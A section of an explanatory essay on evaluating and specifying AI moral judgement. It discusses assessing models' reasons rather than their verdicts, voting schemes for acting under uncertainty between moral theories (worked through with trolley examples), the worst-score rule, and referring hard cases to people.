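### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues think evaluators should mostly stop looking for the right verdict. Reasonable people disagree on complex moral questions, and combining their verdicts can produce an inconsistent set. In a society with many moral views, we expect other people to be reasonable but don't expect them to agree with us. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

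Judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asks people and language models which principles, such as avoiding harm or telling the truth, explain their verdicts. If one judge condemns a lie because it hurts someone and another because it is false, they agree about that lie but may disagree about a harmless one. Knowing their reasons in an ordinary case therefore helps to predict their answers in a hard one.

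Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare pairs of responses to 12 published scenarios. The responses came from six language models and from members of the public, and the assessors judged five things:

- which morally relevant features a response identified
- how it weighted them
- what reasons it gave
- how it reached a conclusion
- what further information it asked for

The models did at least as well as the public on all five. GPT-4o had the largest lead in identifying relevant features, and the fitted scores imply that assessors would prefer its response about 58% of the time. In a second experiment with new scenarios that included irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. Published scenarios had apparently made this easier for the models by already leaving out much of the irrelevant detail.

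Assessing reasons also requires a standard, and people may disagree about what counts as a good reason. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of assessors agreed on which response was better. This was not much above chance, because with 8 to 12 assessors per comparison, the larger side would average 61% to 64% even if everyone chose at random.

*MoReBench* (2025) recruited experts in moral philosophy to help build its test of moral reasoning, part of which covers five moral theories. A tester can ask what a theory implies without deciding whether it is true. However, *Position* (2026), a critique of such evaluations, notes that there is no shared dataset of what each theory endorses, so every benchmark constructs its own. Parts of such a dataset may be hard to fill in. For example, utilitarians disagree about whether to maximize total or average welfare when population size can change,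 so some cases have no single utilitarian answer.

This approach is difficult to apply to a reward model mainly because the model usually gives only a score. The tester can check whether the model's preferences stay within an acceptable range and whether it treats similar cases alike, but has no reasons to assess. The model can score justifications written by others, which shows what reasoning it rewards but not why it prefers one outcome to another. Some reward models write an explanation before giving a score, but the explanation may not be what determines the score. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdicts.

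### Acting under moral uncertainty

Developers who can't settle on one objective could keep several and combine them. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each moral theory a credence, or degree of belief. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley is heading for ten people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it towards two other people or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting.

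| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With equal credences, the average scores are −2.5, −1.5 and −5, so the agent diverts the trolley. But the units are arbitrary. If we multiply all the deontological scores by 10, that theory still recommends the same actions, but the averages become −20.5, −6 and −5, and the agent does nothing.

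Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. In *Nash voting*, each theory is represented by a voter with a limited number of votes, who learns to cast them tactically for or against actions. When they trained agents this way in a small simulated world, each voter put all its votes on its theory's preferred action. The theory with the higher credence won, and the agent almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. In a simpler choice between one person and a larger group, the size of the group made no difference unless the voters had to save votes for a second decision.

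*Variance voting* instead rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread before averaging them. For the table alone, this gives combined scores of −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for diverting and −0.21 for doing nothing, so the agent chooses the compromise. Changing a theory's units doesn't affect the result. In the simulations, agents also chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and did so more often as the number of people at risk rose.

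However, adding an option that no theory recommends can change the result. Suppose an agent can let the trolley hit a group or divert it towards one person, and the group has two people half the time and ten the other half. The spread of each theory's scores is an average over both situations. With ten people at risk, the rescaled utilitarian preference for diverting is 2.8 and the deontological preference for doing nothing is 2, so the agent diverts. If the agent can also press a button that causes a disaster, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one, the preferences shrink to 0.06 and 0.22, and the agent lets the trolley hit the ten people. The button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological scores, so the utilitarian theory has less influence over the choice between the original two options.

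Such a method could give a tester an answer key, but only after someone has chosen the theories, the credences and the voting rule. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a similar objection to keeping several objectives. The system must eventually choose one action, which requires a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. He adds that if values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, there are no correct weights to find. Even if he is right, developers can publish and explain their weights, and critics can show which cases the weights handle badly.

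### The worst-score rule

Developers can avoid using credences by choosing the option whose worst score across the objectives is highest. In the trolley table, the worst scores are −4 for pushing, −2 for diverting and −10 for doing nothing, so diverting is again the right choice under this rule. The objectives must still be scored on a common scale, because multiplying the deontological scores by 10 would make diverting and doing nothing tie at −10.

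The rule protects against outcomes that are disastrous under any of the objectives, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose 10 people each have a welfare of 5, and a plan would result in 20 people with a welfare of 4.9 each. One model scores outcomes by 0.1 times total welfare, and another by average welfare.

| | Total-welfare score | Average-welfare score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10 people at 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
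| Move to 20 people at 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The rule rejects the plan because average welfare would fall by 0.1, even though the other objective would rise by 4.8. It would do so even if the developers thought average welfare had only a 1% chance of being the right objective.

Adding objectives makes this worse. Suppose inaction scores 0 on every objective, so a plan must score above 0 on all of them to pass. If a good plan has an independent 10% chance of failing each of ten objectives, only 35% of good plans pass. With 20 objectives, 12% do. Developers could ignore small losses or leave out implausible objectives, but then they have to decide which losses and objectives qualify.

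### Handing the case to people

A system can also refer a case to people when its objectives conflict by more than some margin, and people can ask for facts that the description leaves out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation. Some participants wanted more information before making a firm judgement, and others changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their reasons, neither of which a single forced choice would have recorded.

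Referral takes a lot of work, though. If 1 case in 1,000 is hard, a system that answers a million questions a day would refer 1,000 of them, and more if optimisation leads it towards hard cases. Referral also can't work when a decision must be immediate, as in a self-driving car. The worst-score rule may be a reasonable fallback if one of the options is safe under every objective.

Someone with the authority to decide can settle what the system should do without claiming to have discovered a moral fact, even if they waver as much as the judges did. Future tests can then use that decision as the intended answer, and if the developers record the reasons for it, later reviewers can reconsider it.
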